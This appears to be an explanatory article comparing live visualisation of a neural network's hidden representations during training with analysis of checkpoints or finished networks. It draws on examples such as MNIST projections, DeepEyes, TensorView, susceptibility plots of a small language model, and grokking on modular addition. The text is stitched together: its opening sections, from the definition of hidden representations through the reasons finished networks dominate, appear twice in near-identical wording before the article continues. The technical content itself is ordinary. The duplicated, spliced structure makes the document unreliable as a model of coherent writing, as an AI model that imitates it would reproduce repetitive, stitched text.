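# Visualising a Neural Network's Hidden Representations During Training, Compared With Analysing the Finished Network

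## What hidden representations are and why most tools examine finished networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It does this in stages, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden representations. They change throughout training because training adjusts the function. Researchers draw pictures of them to see which inputs a network treats as alike, which ones it confuses, and whether it has learned something irrelevant, such as which hospital a scan came from. Most of these pictures show a network after training. Fewer researchers draw them during training, when they can still stop or change the run.

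### A network that reads digits

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The network receives each image as 784 numbers, one per pixel. It has four hidden layers of 1,000 artificial neurons each, followed by an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit.

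A neuron does simple arithmetic. It multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. In symbols, neuron j produces

aⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ xₖ),

where the xₖ are the numbers from the previous layer, the wⱼₖ are the weights and bⱼ is the bias. The result aⱼ is the neuron's activation. The 1,000 activations of one layer for one image make up that layer's hidden representation of the image. The output layer follows a different rule, softmax, which turns its ten sums into ten positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The whole network has about 3.8 million weights and biases, and the word "weights" usually covers both.

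Training starts from random weights. In each training step, the program passes a small batch of images, here 16, through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the answers were. The loss for an image here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Rauber and colleagues trained their final networks on 60,000 images, so one epoch, a full pass through the data, took 3,750 steps, and a hundred epochs took 375,000.

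The program can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point. For this network, a checkpoint takes up about 15 megabytes at four bytes per number. It does not contain activations, so someone has to load the weights and pass images through the network again to get them. Rauber and colleagues always used the same random sample of 2,000 test images as a probe set. Because the images stay the same, any difference in a representation between two checkpoints must come from the weights. The activations of one layer at one checkpoint form a table with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

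### From a thousand numbers to a point on a page

Nobody can see the structure of a table of two million numbers by reading it. A projection replaces each row with two or three coordinates, so that every image becomes a point in a scatter plot and images with similar representations land close together. Researchers usually colour the points by their true class. Reducing a thousand dimensions to two loses information, and projection methods differ mainly in which information they lose. Three methods recur throughout this field.

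Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, and then, at right angles to it, the direction with the most remaining spread. These directions become the axes of the plot. Each coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original 1,000 numbers, so anyone can apply the same two sums to new images or to a later checkpoint. But two groups that differ only along the other 998 directions will overlap in the plot.

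t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) gives up overall shape in order to keep neighbours together. It first converts the distances between representations into probabilities, high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones; a setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count. It then scatters the points on the page, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and shifts the points bit by bit until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as they can. Clusters tend to come out clearly. Their sizes and the gaps between them mean much less, and a second run from a different random start can give a different arrangement. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of visual tools for neural networks, also warn that t-SNE is sensitive to its settings.

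Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then lays out the points on the page, pulling linked points together and pushing apart pairs picked at random. The results look much like those of t-SNE, and readers should be equally cautious about distances between clusters. UMAP usually runs faster on large sets of points, and standard versions can place new points in an existing layout.

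For the digit network, Rauber and colleagues made plots with a fast version of t-SNE and scored each one by its neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the same class, averaged over all points. The plot of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. The plot of the last hidden layer of an untrained network, with random weights, scored 83.78%, only about five points lower, and the digits already formed visible clusters. After 100 epochs of training, the classes were much better separated, and some of the points that still appeared among another class were images that the network misclassified.

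The untrained network's score deserves more attention than it usually gets. Digits with different pixels still differ after passing through a few layers with random weights, so clusters in a single picture are weak evidence that training has achieved anything. Any series of pictures needs a baseline taken before the first training step.

### Live view, checkpoint replay, final network

In the untrained digit network, the clusters for 4 and 9 were visibly related. A developer who wants to know when training separates the two digits can use a live view. The training program passes the probe set through the network at the end of every epoch, and a new picture, or frame, appears during the next epoch. If the 4s and 9s are still mixed together at epoch 20, the developer can stop the run and change something.

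Checkpoint replay produces the same frames after the run has ended. The developer saves the weights after each of the 100 epochs, about 1.5 gigabytes in all, and later passes the probe set through every saved copy. There is no hurry, and the developer can repeat this with another layer or probe set. But replay can't show what happened between checkpoints, and the developer sees the frames too late to fix a problem during the run.

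Someone who has only the final network can tell that it separates 4s from 9s but not when it began to, because the final weights contain no record of their earlier values. Analysing the final network and replaying saved checkpoints are both called post-hoc analysis because both take place after training, but only checkpoint replay can show roughly when the separation began.

It is often unclear from a published figure whether it was drawn during training or afterwards. *ExamPle*, a paper on a network that predicts small secreted peptides in plants, contains PCA and t-SNE plots of the test samples at several epochs. The two classes are mixed at first and then separate. The plots would look the same whether the researchers drew them during the run or from saved checkpoints a month later, but only plots drawn during the run could have helped them adjust it.

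The word "live" can also be confusing because it may refer to the input or to the training. The Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program from 2015, takes webcam video and displays what Hohman and colleagues call "live activations", which are the responses of a network's filters to the video. The network has already finished training, so the display changes only when the video does. In a live view of training, the inputs stay fixed and the picture changes because the weights change. TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool that trains a tiny network in the web browser while the user watches, is live in this sense.

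### What the surveys counted

People often say that most tools for looking inside neural networks work on finished ones. Surveys of the field support this, though less clearly than one might expect.

Hohman and colleagues sorted the literature by whether visualisation takes place during training, after it, or both. Their overview table covers 38 works, and their text discusses eight systems for use during training and five for use after it. On that evidence, systems that run during training were not rare. Tools for finished networks are more common overall because of algorithms that are not full systems. Attribution methods mark the parts of an input that contributed most to an output, and feature visualisation generates an artificial input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class. Hohman and colleagues observe that many of these techniques, if not most, run after training.

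In 2018, watching a training run was already common, but watching its hidden representations was still uncommon. Six of the eight systems gave a main place to charts of loss, accuracy and similar figures. Only two, DeepEyes and a system by Chung and others, had a projection among their main views.

*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) covers 259 papers and divides them by stage: 37 concern the time before model building, 78 the time during it and 144 the time after it. "During model building" refers to the phase of a project in which developers design, examine and improve a model, and a paper can belong there without involving a running job. The last two figures are therefore not a count of live tools against post-hoc tools. Thirty of the 78 papers are about understanding how a model works. Most of the 144 later papers help people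 in some application explore a model's output without showing its internals. The category closest to the present subject is model diagnosis, with 19 papers, about 7% of the total. The survey describes it as finding errors in training by exploring the training process, which doesn't require the training to be still in progress.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) reviews 67 interactive systems that help to explain neural networks, the most recent from 2022. Twenty-two of the systems deal with learned features, the patterns to which particular neurons or layers respond. Almost all of these 22 need a trained network as input, and only a couple let the user follow how the learned knowledge develops during training. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that watching training in real time is "barely present in the literature",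 and they recommend it as a direction for research.

Part of that scarcity comes from the surveys' selection rules. La Rosa and colleagues left out static pictures, tools for monitoring performance, and tools that focus on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, images or other data). A plain scatter plot of activations that refreshes every epoch could be excluded for more than one of these reasons. The surveys therefore support the claim that live pictures of hidden representations are uncommon, but they don't provide a percentage.

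### Why finished networks dominate

The most basic reason most tools examine finished networks is that the weights no longer change. In class activation maximisation, the form of feature visualisation that *ShapeShop* (2017) offers beginners, the program starts from an initial image and alters it repeatedly until the network firmly classifies it as, say, a circle. The weights stay fixed while this happens. If training continued, each alteration would be based on a slightly different network, and the final image would not describe any of them. A developer can freeze a copy of the network partway through training and apply the method to that, but the work has to start again for the next copy, which is slow for many methods.

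Finished networks are also easier to share. Developers publish trained weights, so many researchers can examine the same network and check each other's results. A training run happens once, on somebody's machines, and outsiders rarely have access to it. Tool builders have therefore designed for trained networks. LSTMVis, a tool for networks that process sequences such as text, keeps training entirely separate and takes a trained model as its input. RNNVis, which serves a similar purpose, accepts several trained models at once and compares them. The Embedding Projector displays embeddings in two or three dimensions and lets the user inspect a point's neighbours, look for clusters, and search for meaningful directions. In the use that Hohman and colleagues describe, the user opens the tool only after training the network and computing activations for a test set.

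Analysing a finished network also avoids taking resources from the training run, whereas a live view uses processors, memory and developer time that the run needs. Hohman and colleagues say that, to be more widely adopted, visual tools must handle the largest current models without slowing them down or lengthening their development. Some of the tools they reviewed scaled poorly, and projections become hard to read when they contain too many points.

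Finally, explaining a released model is a different task from guiding a training run. A doctor using a network wants to know why it made its prediction for a particular patient, and the network's state at epoch 12 doesn't help her. Someone training a network wants to know whether to continue. This difference partly explains why most tools examine finished networks, though I would not give it too much weight.

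## What hidden representations are and why most tools examine finished networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It computes the output in stages, and each stage passes a list of numbers to the next. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden representations. They change throughout training because training adjusts the function. Researchers draw pictures of them to see which inputs a network treats as alike, which ones it confuses, and whether it has learned something irrelevant, such as which hospital a scan came from. Most of these pictures show a network after training. Less work has been done on drawing them during training, when researchers can still stop or change the run.

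### A network that reads digits

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The network receives each image as 784 numbers, one per pixel. It has four hidden layers of 1,000 artificial neurons each, followed by an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit.

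A neuron does simple arithmetic. It multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. In symbols, neuron j produces

aⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ xₖ),

where the xₖ are the numbers from the previous layer, the wⱼₖ are the weights and bⱼ is the bias. The result aⱼ is the neuron's activation. The 1,000 activations of one layer for one image make up that layer's hidden representation of the image. The output layer follows a different rule, softmax, which turns its ten sums into ten positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The whole network has about 3.8 million weights and biases, and the word "weights" usually covers both.

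Training starts from random weights. In each training step, the program passes a small batch of images, here 16, through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the answers were. The loss for an image here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Rauber and colleagues trained their final networks on 60,000 images, so one epoch, a full pass through the data, took 3,750 steps, and 100 epochs took 375,000.

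At any point the program can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. For this network, a checkpoint takes up about 15 megabytes at four bytes per number. It contains no activations, so to get them someone has to load the weights and pass images through the network again. Rauber and colleagues always used the same random sample of 2,000 test images. Such a fixed sample is called a probe set. Because the images stay the same, any difference in a representation between two checkpoints must come from the weights. The activations of one layer at one checkpoint form a table with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

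### From a thousand numbers to a point on a page

Nobody can see the structure in a table of two million numbers. A projection replaces each row with two or three coordinates, so that every image becomes a point in a scatter plot and images with similar representations are close together. The person drawing the plot usually colours the points by their true class. Reducing a thousand dimensions to two loses information, and projection methods differ mainly in which information they lose. Three of these methods recur throughout the field.

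Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and uses these two directions as the axes of the plot. Each coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original 1,000 numbers, so anyone can apply the same two sums to new images or to a later checkpoint. But two groups that differ only along the other 998 directions will overlap in the plot.

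t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) gives up overall shape in order to keep neighbours together. It first converts the distances between representations into probabilities, high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones; one setting, the perplexity, fixes roughly how many neighbours count. It then scatters the points on the page, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and shifts the points bit by bit until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as they can. Clusters tend to come out clearly. Their sizes and the gaps between them mean much less, and a second run from a different random start can give a different arrangement. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of visual tools for neural networks, also warn that t-SNE is sensitive to its settings.

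Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. The results look much like those of t-SNE and call for the same caution about distances between clusters. UMAP usually runs faster on large sets of points, and standard versions can add new points to an existing layout.

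For the digit network, Rauber and colleagues used a fast version of t-SNE and scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, the share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the same class, averaged over all points. The plot of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. The plot of the untrained network's last hidden layer scored 83.78%, and the digits already formed visible clusters, even though the network's weights were random. After 100 epochs of training, the classes were much better separated, and some of the points that still sat among another class were images that the network misclassified.

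Digits that differ in their pixels still differ after passing through a few layers of random weights, which helps explain the untrained network's score. Clusters in a single picture are therefore weak evidence that training has achieved anything. Any series of pictures needs one from before the first training step as a baseline.

### Live view, checkpoint replay, final network

Handwritten 4s and 9s look alike, so a developer may want to know when a network learns to separate them during training. A live view is one way to find out. The training program passes the probe set through the network at the end of every epoch, and a new picture, or frame, appears during the next epoch. If the 4s and 9s still overlap at epoch 20, the developer can stop the run and change something.

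Checkpoint replay produces the same frames after training ends. The developer saves the weights after each of the 100 epochs, about 1.5 gigabytes in all, and later passes the probe set through every saved copy. There is no hurry, and the developer can repeat the analysis with another layer or probe set. But replay can't show what happened between checkpoints, and the frames come too late to help the developer fix a failing run.

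Someone who has only the final network can tell that it separates 4s from 9s but not when it began to, because the final weights carry no record of their earlier values. Analysing the final network and replaying saved checkpoints are both called post-hoc analysis, since both take place after training, but replay can also show how the network changed during training.

It is often impossible to tell from a published figure alone whether researchers drew it during training or later from saved checkpoints. *ExamPle*, a paper on a network that predicts small secreted peptides in plants, contains PCA and t-SNE plots of the test samples at several epochs, in which the two classes start mixed and then separate. The plots would look the same either way, but researchers could have acted on them during training only if they drew them then.

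The word "live" can also cause confusion because it may describe either a network's input or its training. The Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program from 2015, takes video from a webcam and displays what Hohman and colleagues call "live activations", the responses of a network's filters to the video. The network has already finished training, so the display changes only when the video does. In a live view of training, the inputs stay fixed and the display changes because the weights do. TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool that trains a tiny network in the web browser while the user watches, is live in this second sense.

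### What the surveys counted

People often say that most tools for looking inside neural networks work on finished ones. Surveys of the field support this, though less clearly than one might expect.

Hohman and colleagues sorted the literature by whether visualisation takes place during training, after it, or both. Their overview table covers 38 works. Their text names eight systems for use during training and only five for use after it, which suggests that systems that run alongside training were not rare. Visualisation after training is still more common overall because of algorithms that are not full systems. Attribution methods mark the parts of an input that contributed most to an output, and feature visualisation generates an artificial input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class. Hohman and colleagues observe that many of these techniques, if not most, run after training.

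Six of the eight systems had charts of loss, accuracy and similar figures among their main views. Only two, DeepEyes and a system by Chung and others, had a projection among theirs. In 2018, then, it was already common to watch a training run, but uncommon to watch its hidden representations.

*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is broader. It sorts 259 papers by stage, with 37 on the time before model building, 78 on the time during it and 144 on the time after it. "During model building" means the phase of a project in which developers design, examine and improve a model, and it can include papers that don't involve a running training job. The last two figures are therefore not a count of live tools against post-hoc tools. Thirty of the 78 papers are about understanding how a model works. The 144 later papers mostly help people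 in some application explore a model's output, without showing its internals. The category closest to the present subject is model diagnosis, which has 19 papers, about 7% of the total. Yuan and colleagues describe it as finding errors in training by exploring the training process, but that description doesn't require training to be still in progress.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) reviews 67 interactive systems that help to explain neural networks, the most recent of them from 2022. Twenty-two of the systems deal with learned features, the patterns to which particular neurons or layers respond. Almost all of these need a trained network as input, and only a couple let the user follow how the learned knowledge develops during training. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that watching training in real time is "barely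 present in the literature", and they recommend it as a direction for research.

Part of that scarcity comes from the surveys' selection rules. La Rosa and colleagues left out static pictures, tools for monitoring performance, and tools that focus on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, images or other data). More than one of these rules could exclude a plain scatter plot of activations that refreshes every epoch. The surveys therefore support the claim that live pictures of hidden representations are uncommon, but not a specific percentage.

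### Why finished networks dominate

The most basic reason is that a finished network's weights no longer change. Class activation maximisation, the form of feature visualisation that *ShapeShop* (2017) offers to beginners, starts from an initial image and alters it repeatedly until the network classifies it with high confidence as, say, a circle. The weights stay fixed throughout. If training continued in the meantime, each alteration would suit a slightly different network, and the final image would describe none of them. A developer can freeze a copy of the network during training and apply the method to that, but has to start again for the next copy.

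Finished networks are also easier to share. Developers publish trained weights, so many researchers can examine the same network and check each other's results. A training run happens once, on the developer's machines, and outsiders rarely have access to it. Tool builders have therefore designed for trained models. LSTMVis, a tool for networks that process sequences such as text, keeps training entirely separate and takes a trained model as input. RNNVis, which serves a similar purpose, accepts several trained models and compares them. The Embedding Projector displays embeddings in two or three dimensions and lets the user inspect a point's neighbours, look for clusters, and search for directions that carry a meaning. In the use that Hohman and colleagues describe, the user trains the network, computes activations for a test set, and then opens the tool.

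Analysing a finished network also takes nothing from the training run, whereas a live view competes with it for processors, memory and the developer's time. Hohman and colleagues say visual tools will be more widely adopted only if they can handle state-of-the-art models without slowing them down or lengthening their development. Some of the tools they reviewed could not handle large models.

Explaining a released model is a different job from steering a training run. A doctor who receives a prediction from a network wants to know why it made that prediction for this patient, and the network's state at epoch 12 doesn't help with that. Someone training a network wants to know whether to carry on. Most tools are built for people who train networks, so the needs of users like the doctor probably don't explain why post-hoc tools dominate. In slides presenting the 2018 survey, Hohman counts 30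 of the 38 works as designed for model developers, and La Rosa and colleagues found that only 10 of their 67 systems suit people with little or no knowledge of deep learning. The tools mostly help developers with interpretation, which 36 of the 38 works support.

These reasons concern convenience, access and purpose, and they don't imply that the finished network contains everything worth knowing about how it developed.

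### What developers watch instead

During training, the usual display is a line chart. After each epoch, the program computes the loss, the accuracy and perhaps the training time, and adds a point to each curve. Developers use the curves to judge whether the network has begun to learn, is approaching its best performance, or has started to memorise the training data.

TensorBoard, the open-source dashboard that Google supplies with its TensorFlow library, is the best-known example. It runs alongside the training job, updates as new figures arrive, and gives much of its screen to such charts, which can overlay several runs. It can also draw the network's architecture as a diagram. Hohman and colleagues value these curves as key indicators but point out that a single number leaves out a lot. Two runs can have the same loss even if one of them sorts images by a feature its developer would have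 rejected. A few systems went further, including Deep View, which replaced the loss with two measures of its own, one for how well neurons distinguish classes and one for the density of the layers' outputs, so that the user could spot overfitting early in the run.

A developer can add a picture of hidden representations to an ordinary dashboard with little code. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* describes a tool that plugs into the validation stage of a training loop in MONAI, a library for medical imaging. In the paper's case study, the inputs are tiles cut from images of tissue slides, each labelled with the institution that supplied the slide. The tool extracts the activations, draws a UMAP plot, and runs linear probing, which means fitting a linear classifier to the activations to see whether it can recover a label. If it can recover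 the institution, the network has encoded where a slide came from and may be relying on that instead of on the tissue. The results can go to TensorBoard, a web page or a console. The developer can run the procedure only every few epochs so that it slows training less.

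## Deciding whether a live view is worth having

A live view is worth building only if somebody must act during the run and could not time that action correctly without the view. Otherwise, checkpoint replay gives the same pictures with less trouble. For example, the tool for pathology images can show a developer halfway through training that the network has encoded which institution supplied each slide. Learning this during training rather than a week later helps only if the developer would act on it before the run ends.

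A developer can act on a live view in only a few ways. They can stop the run to save the remaining compute, or roll it back by reloading a checkpoint from before the problem and continuing with something changed. They can also let the run continue but change the training data or the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They can prune parts of the network that contribute nothing, so that the remaining steps take less compute. Finally, an unexpected change inside the network can prompt them to run an evaluation, a set of behavioural tests that would be too slow or expensive to run at every checkpoint.

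*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a four-step procedure for acting during training. Developers monitor a quantity at successive checkpoints. They decide in advance what range is acceptable and what they will do if the quantity leaves it. They intervene when that happens, then check that the intervention worked and that the problem does not return later in the run. Individual studies have demonstrated single steps, but according to the survey no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale. The second step is also a good test of whether a live view is worth having. A team that can't write down how it would respond to a change in the view can probably wait and analyse the finished network.

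### Three early systems for changing a run

Between 2016 and 2018, three research groups built systems that let developers act on what they see during training. All three groups worked with convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge, wherever it occurs in the image.

*ReVACNN* (Chung, Suh and colleagues, 2016) gave users the most control. The system trains a network in a web browser and draws it as a diagram of jittering filters. Filters with larger average gradients (the slopes that determine how training adjusts their weights) move more, so a filter that stays still has largely stopped learning. A t-SNE plot arranges the filters of a layer by their weights, their gradients or their responses to an image. During training, users can add or remove filters and layers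 with a click and change the learning rate, the batch size and other settings.

The evidence that a live view helps is one example from Chung and colleagues. A network with 20 filters in each of its three convolutional layers reached a loss well below 1.19, while a network with one more filter in the last of these layers, trained from scratch, never got below 1.48. They then trained the smaller network for 15 epochs, added the extra filter, and continued training. The enlarged network kept its relatively good loss, so they concluded that the larger network is easier to reach by growing it than by training it from the start. But one extra filter in 61 is unlikely to cause such a large difference, and with a single run of each kind, an unlucky random start could explain it equally well. They also chose when to add the filter by looking for a plateau in the loss curve, which an ordinary dashboard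 would have shown.

In the t-SNE plot at epoch 30, when accuracy was 0.32, the filters formed clusters, which Chung and colleagues took to mean that many of them detected the same thing. At epoch 120, when accuracy was 0.78, the filters were spread out evenly. Clusters may therefore be a useful sign of a badly trained network. However, the two plots come from different points in training, so they don't show that clusters distinguish a failing run from a healthy one that is still early in training.

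*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) is built around the decisions a network's designer has to make, such as whether a layer is too large or unnecessary. It first helps the user find layers that have settled. To do this, it samples small patches of the training images, records how strongly each filter in a layer responds to a patch, scales the responses to add up to one, and computes their perplexity. If only one filter responds, the perplexity is 1, and if 20 filters respond equally, it is 20. A histogram shows the perplexities for all the sampled patches. Once the histogram stops shifting, the user can examine that layer in detail while the rest of the network is still learning.

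In a network for handwritten digits, a heat map after 100 training steps showed that ten of the 20 filters in the first layer barely responded to anything. Pezzotti and colleagues cut this layer to ten filters and a later layer from 500 neurons to 100. The original and smaller networks both reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps. In a second network, which detects dividing cells in images of tumour tissue, they found that the two classes were already well separated in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy stayed at 95.9% after they removed that layer. The researchers who had built the original tumour network said they had reached the same conclusions after several blind modifications.

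This is better evidence than the extra filter, because it shows pictures of a network's internals leading to sound design decisions. In both cases, though, Pezzotti and colleagues changed the design and trained the network again, and a picture of the finished first version could have led them to the same change. The live view let them start the next design sooner, since some layers settled within a few hundred steps, but they did not measure how much time this saved. In a third case, where retraining takes more than seven hours, the view showed that a late layer hardly responded to images of geometric compositions, but they did not report an improved network.

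Chen, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *TensorView*, did change the network during the run on the basis of its activations. They trained a small digit network with 16 filters in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second. At the end of each epoch, their program adds up each filter's responses over the training images, position by position, and calculates the correlation between every pair of filters. Pairs with a correlation above 0.9 are candidates for merging. If two filters have nearly equal activations a₁ and a₂, and the next layer multiplies them by weights v₁ and v₂, then

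v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ ≈ (v₁ + v₂)a₁,

so the program can delete the second filter and add its outgoing weight to that of the first. After 40 epochs, 10 and 27 filters remained. Accuracy was the same as for the original network, 99.2%, and the number of multiply-and-add operations had dropped from 3.2 million to 2.7 million, or about 16%.

A correlation of 0.9 is a weaker condition than the formula requires. Two filters can correlate perfectly while one responds twice as strongly as the other, and their totals can match even if they respond to different images. Later training steps can correct the resulting errors, which may be why the accuracy held up. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and did not report how much training time it saved. Plots of the activations suggested the rule, but once someone has set the threshold, a program can apply it without anyone watching.

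TensorView also plots the size of the weights and gradients in each layer. At a learning rate of 0.0001, training progressed slowly but steadily. At 0.01, the gradients in the first layer soon dropped to zero and learning stopped. A developer who sees this can restart with a lower rate within minutes instead of waiting for the run to end. The loss curve would probably also show that something was wrong, but not in which layer.

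None of the three groups compared developers who had a live view with developers who had only loss curves or saved checkpoints. Their results show that users can change a network partway through training and that pictures can suggest sensible changes, but not how much developers gain from seeing the pictures early.

### What checkpoint replay can recover

Replay allows slower and more ambitious analysis. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used it to follow the development of a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word, part of a word, or symbol) in a text. The model has about 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that gather information from earlier positions in the text. Training took 50,000 steps, and the paper shows the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

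Their pictures do not show activations. Each point is a token in its context, and its position depends on 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each attention head. A susceptibility measures how a head is involved in predicting that particular token. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, had introduced the method for language models shortly before. The program starts from the weights in a checkpoint and shifts them at random by small amounts, many times over, favouring shifts that keep the overall loss low. It uses these shifts to estimate

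χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L).

ΔL is the change in the overall loss when only the weights of the chosen head move, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities in the brackets tend to rise together. A negative susceptibility means damage to the head tends to raise the loss on this token more than on others, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility means the damage tends to raise the loss on this token less than on others, or even lower it, so the head seems to make the token harder to predict.

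Wang and colleagues computed the 16 numbers for 260,000 tokens, drawn equally from 13 collections of text that included computer code, legal opinions and e-mails. They made a UMAP plot for each checkpoint and coloured the points by type of token, such as the start of a word, a number or a space. The sampling used four chains of random shifts with 100 draws, which takes far more computation than passing a probe set through the network once. The extra computation hardly matters after the run, but it would be a serious obstacle to drawing the plots live.

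At step 900, the points formed a long, thin body with the colours mixed together. It was thin because a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation. This direction mostly reflects whether the heads on average support or oppose a token. The colours were still mixed at step 9,000, but by step 17,500 they had separated into stripes and the body had thickened.

The thickening reflects the formation of the induction circuit, a group of heads that continue repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared and the model reads "the" again, heads in the first layer supply information about which token preceded which, and heads in the second layer use it to predict "cat". Earlier studies of the same model had identified these heads and worked out when the circuit forms, so Wang and colleagues could check their pictures against those findings. They also confirmed the change without UMAP. Among tokens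 that complete a repeated sequence, the share of variation along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

The plots also showed a structure that nobody had been looking for. By step 9,000, a cluster of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens had separated from the main body. It later rejoined the body as a protrusion, which Wang and colleagues named the "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and the number of preceding ones increases towards the edge, where some tokens sit in stretches of hundreds of spaces. The model seems to have learned to count them, though nobody has explained how. To guard against artefacts, Wang and colleagues redrew their plots with UMAP's neighbour setting at values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. However, the fin is not visible in a three-dimensional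 PCA plot of the same data, so a live view that used only the first three components would have missed it. The information that separates the fin apparently lies in the fourth component or beyond.

Three more models, trained from other random starts and with the data in a different order, developed much the same layout, including a fin. In one of them, as in the original run, the spacing tokens broke away before rejoining, but in the other two they did not. Someone watching the original run at step 9,000 would have seen a detached cluster, but could not have known whether it was a fault without seeing the end of that run and the other three runs. The choice of checkpoints also depended on hindsight, because they mark the ends of developmental stages that earlier researchers had identified from a curve covering the whole of training.

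Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the size of the model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues have since computed susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable clusters among 780,000 tokens (*Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026). They clustered the susceptibilities directly and used UMAP only for illustration. The clusters remained coherent in related models with up to 1.4 billion weights. These results make it less likely that the structure appears only in tiny models or is an artefact of UMAP, but they come from trained models and don't show how the clusters develop.

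Hindsight logging, which re-runs parts of the training to recover measurements that nobody took, can fill some of the gaps between checkpoints.

### Measures that come from the finished network

The best-known example of hidden progress during training comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

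To find out what had happened, Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart. They found that it places each number on a circle and adds numbers by rotation. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The network combines the pairs for a and b with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine, and then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is highest when c is the correct sum. The network does this with five frequencies at once, and their waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%.

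Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

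For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. It built its general method between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. During this period, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network discarded its memorised answers. The process depended on weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights and so favours the method that needs smaller ones.

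This is a weaker argument for looking inside a network during training than it first appears, because nobody could have plotted restricted loss during this run. The five frequencies became known only after it had ended, and another run may settle on different ones. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies and can be computed without knowing which ones matter. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when test loss was falling anyway. The sum of the squared weights fell earlier, and anyone can compute it for any network, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. Even with restricted loss, nobody could have predicted when the jump would come, since there is no known value of that loss at which the jump must happen.

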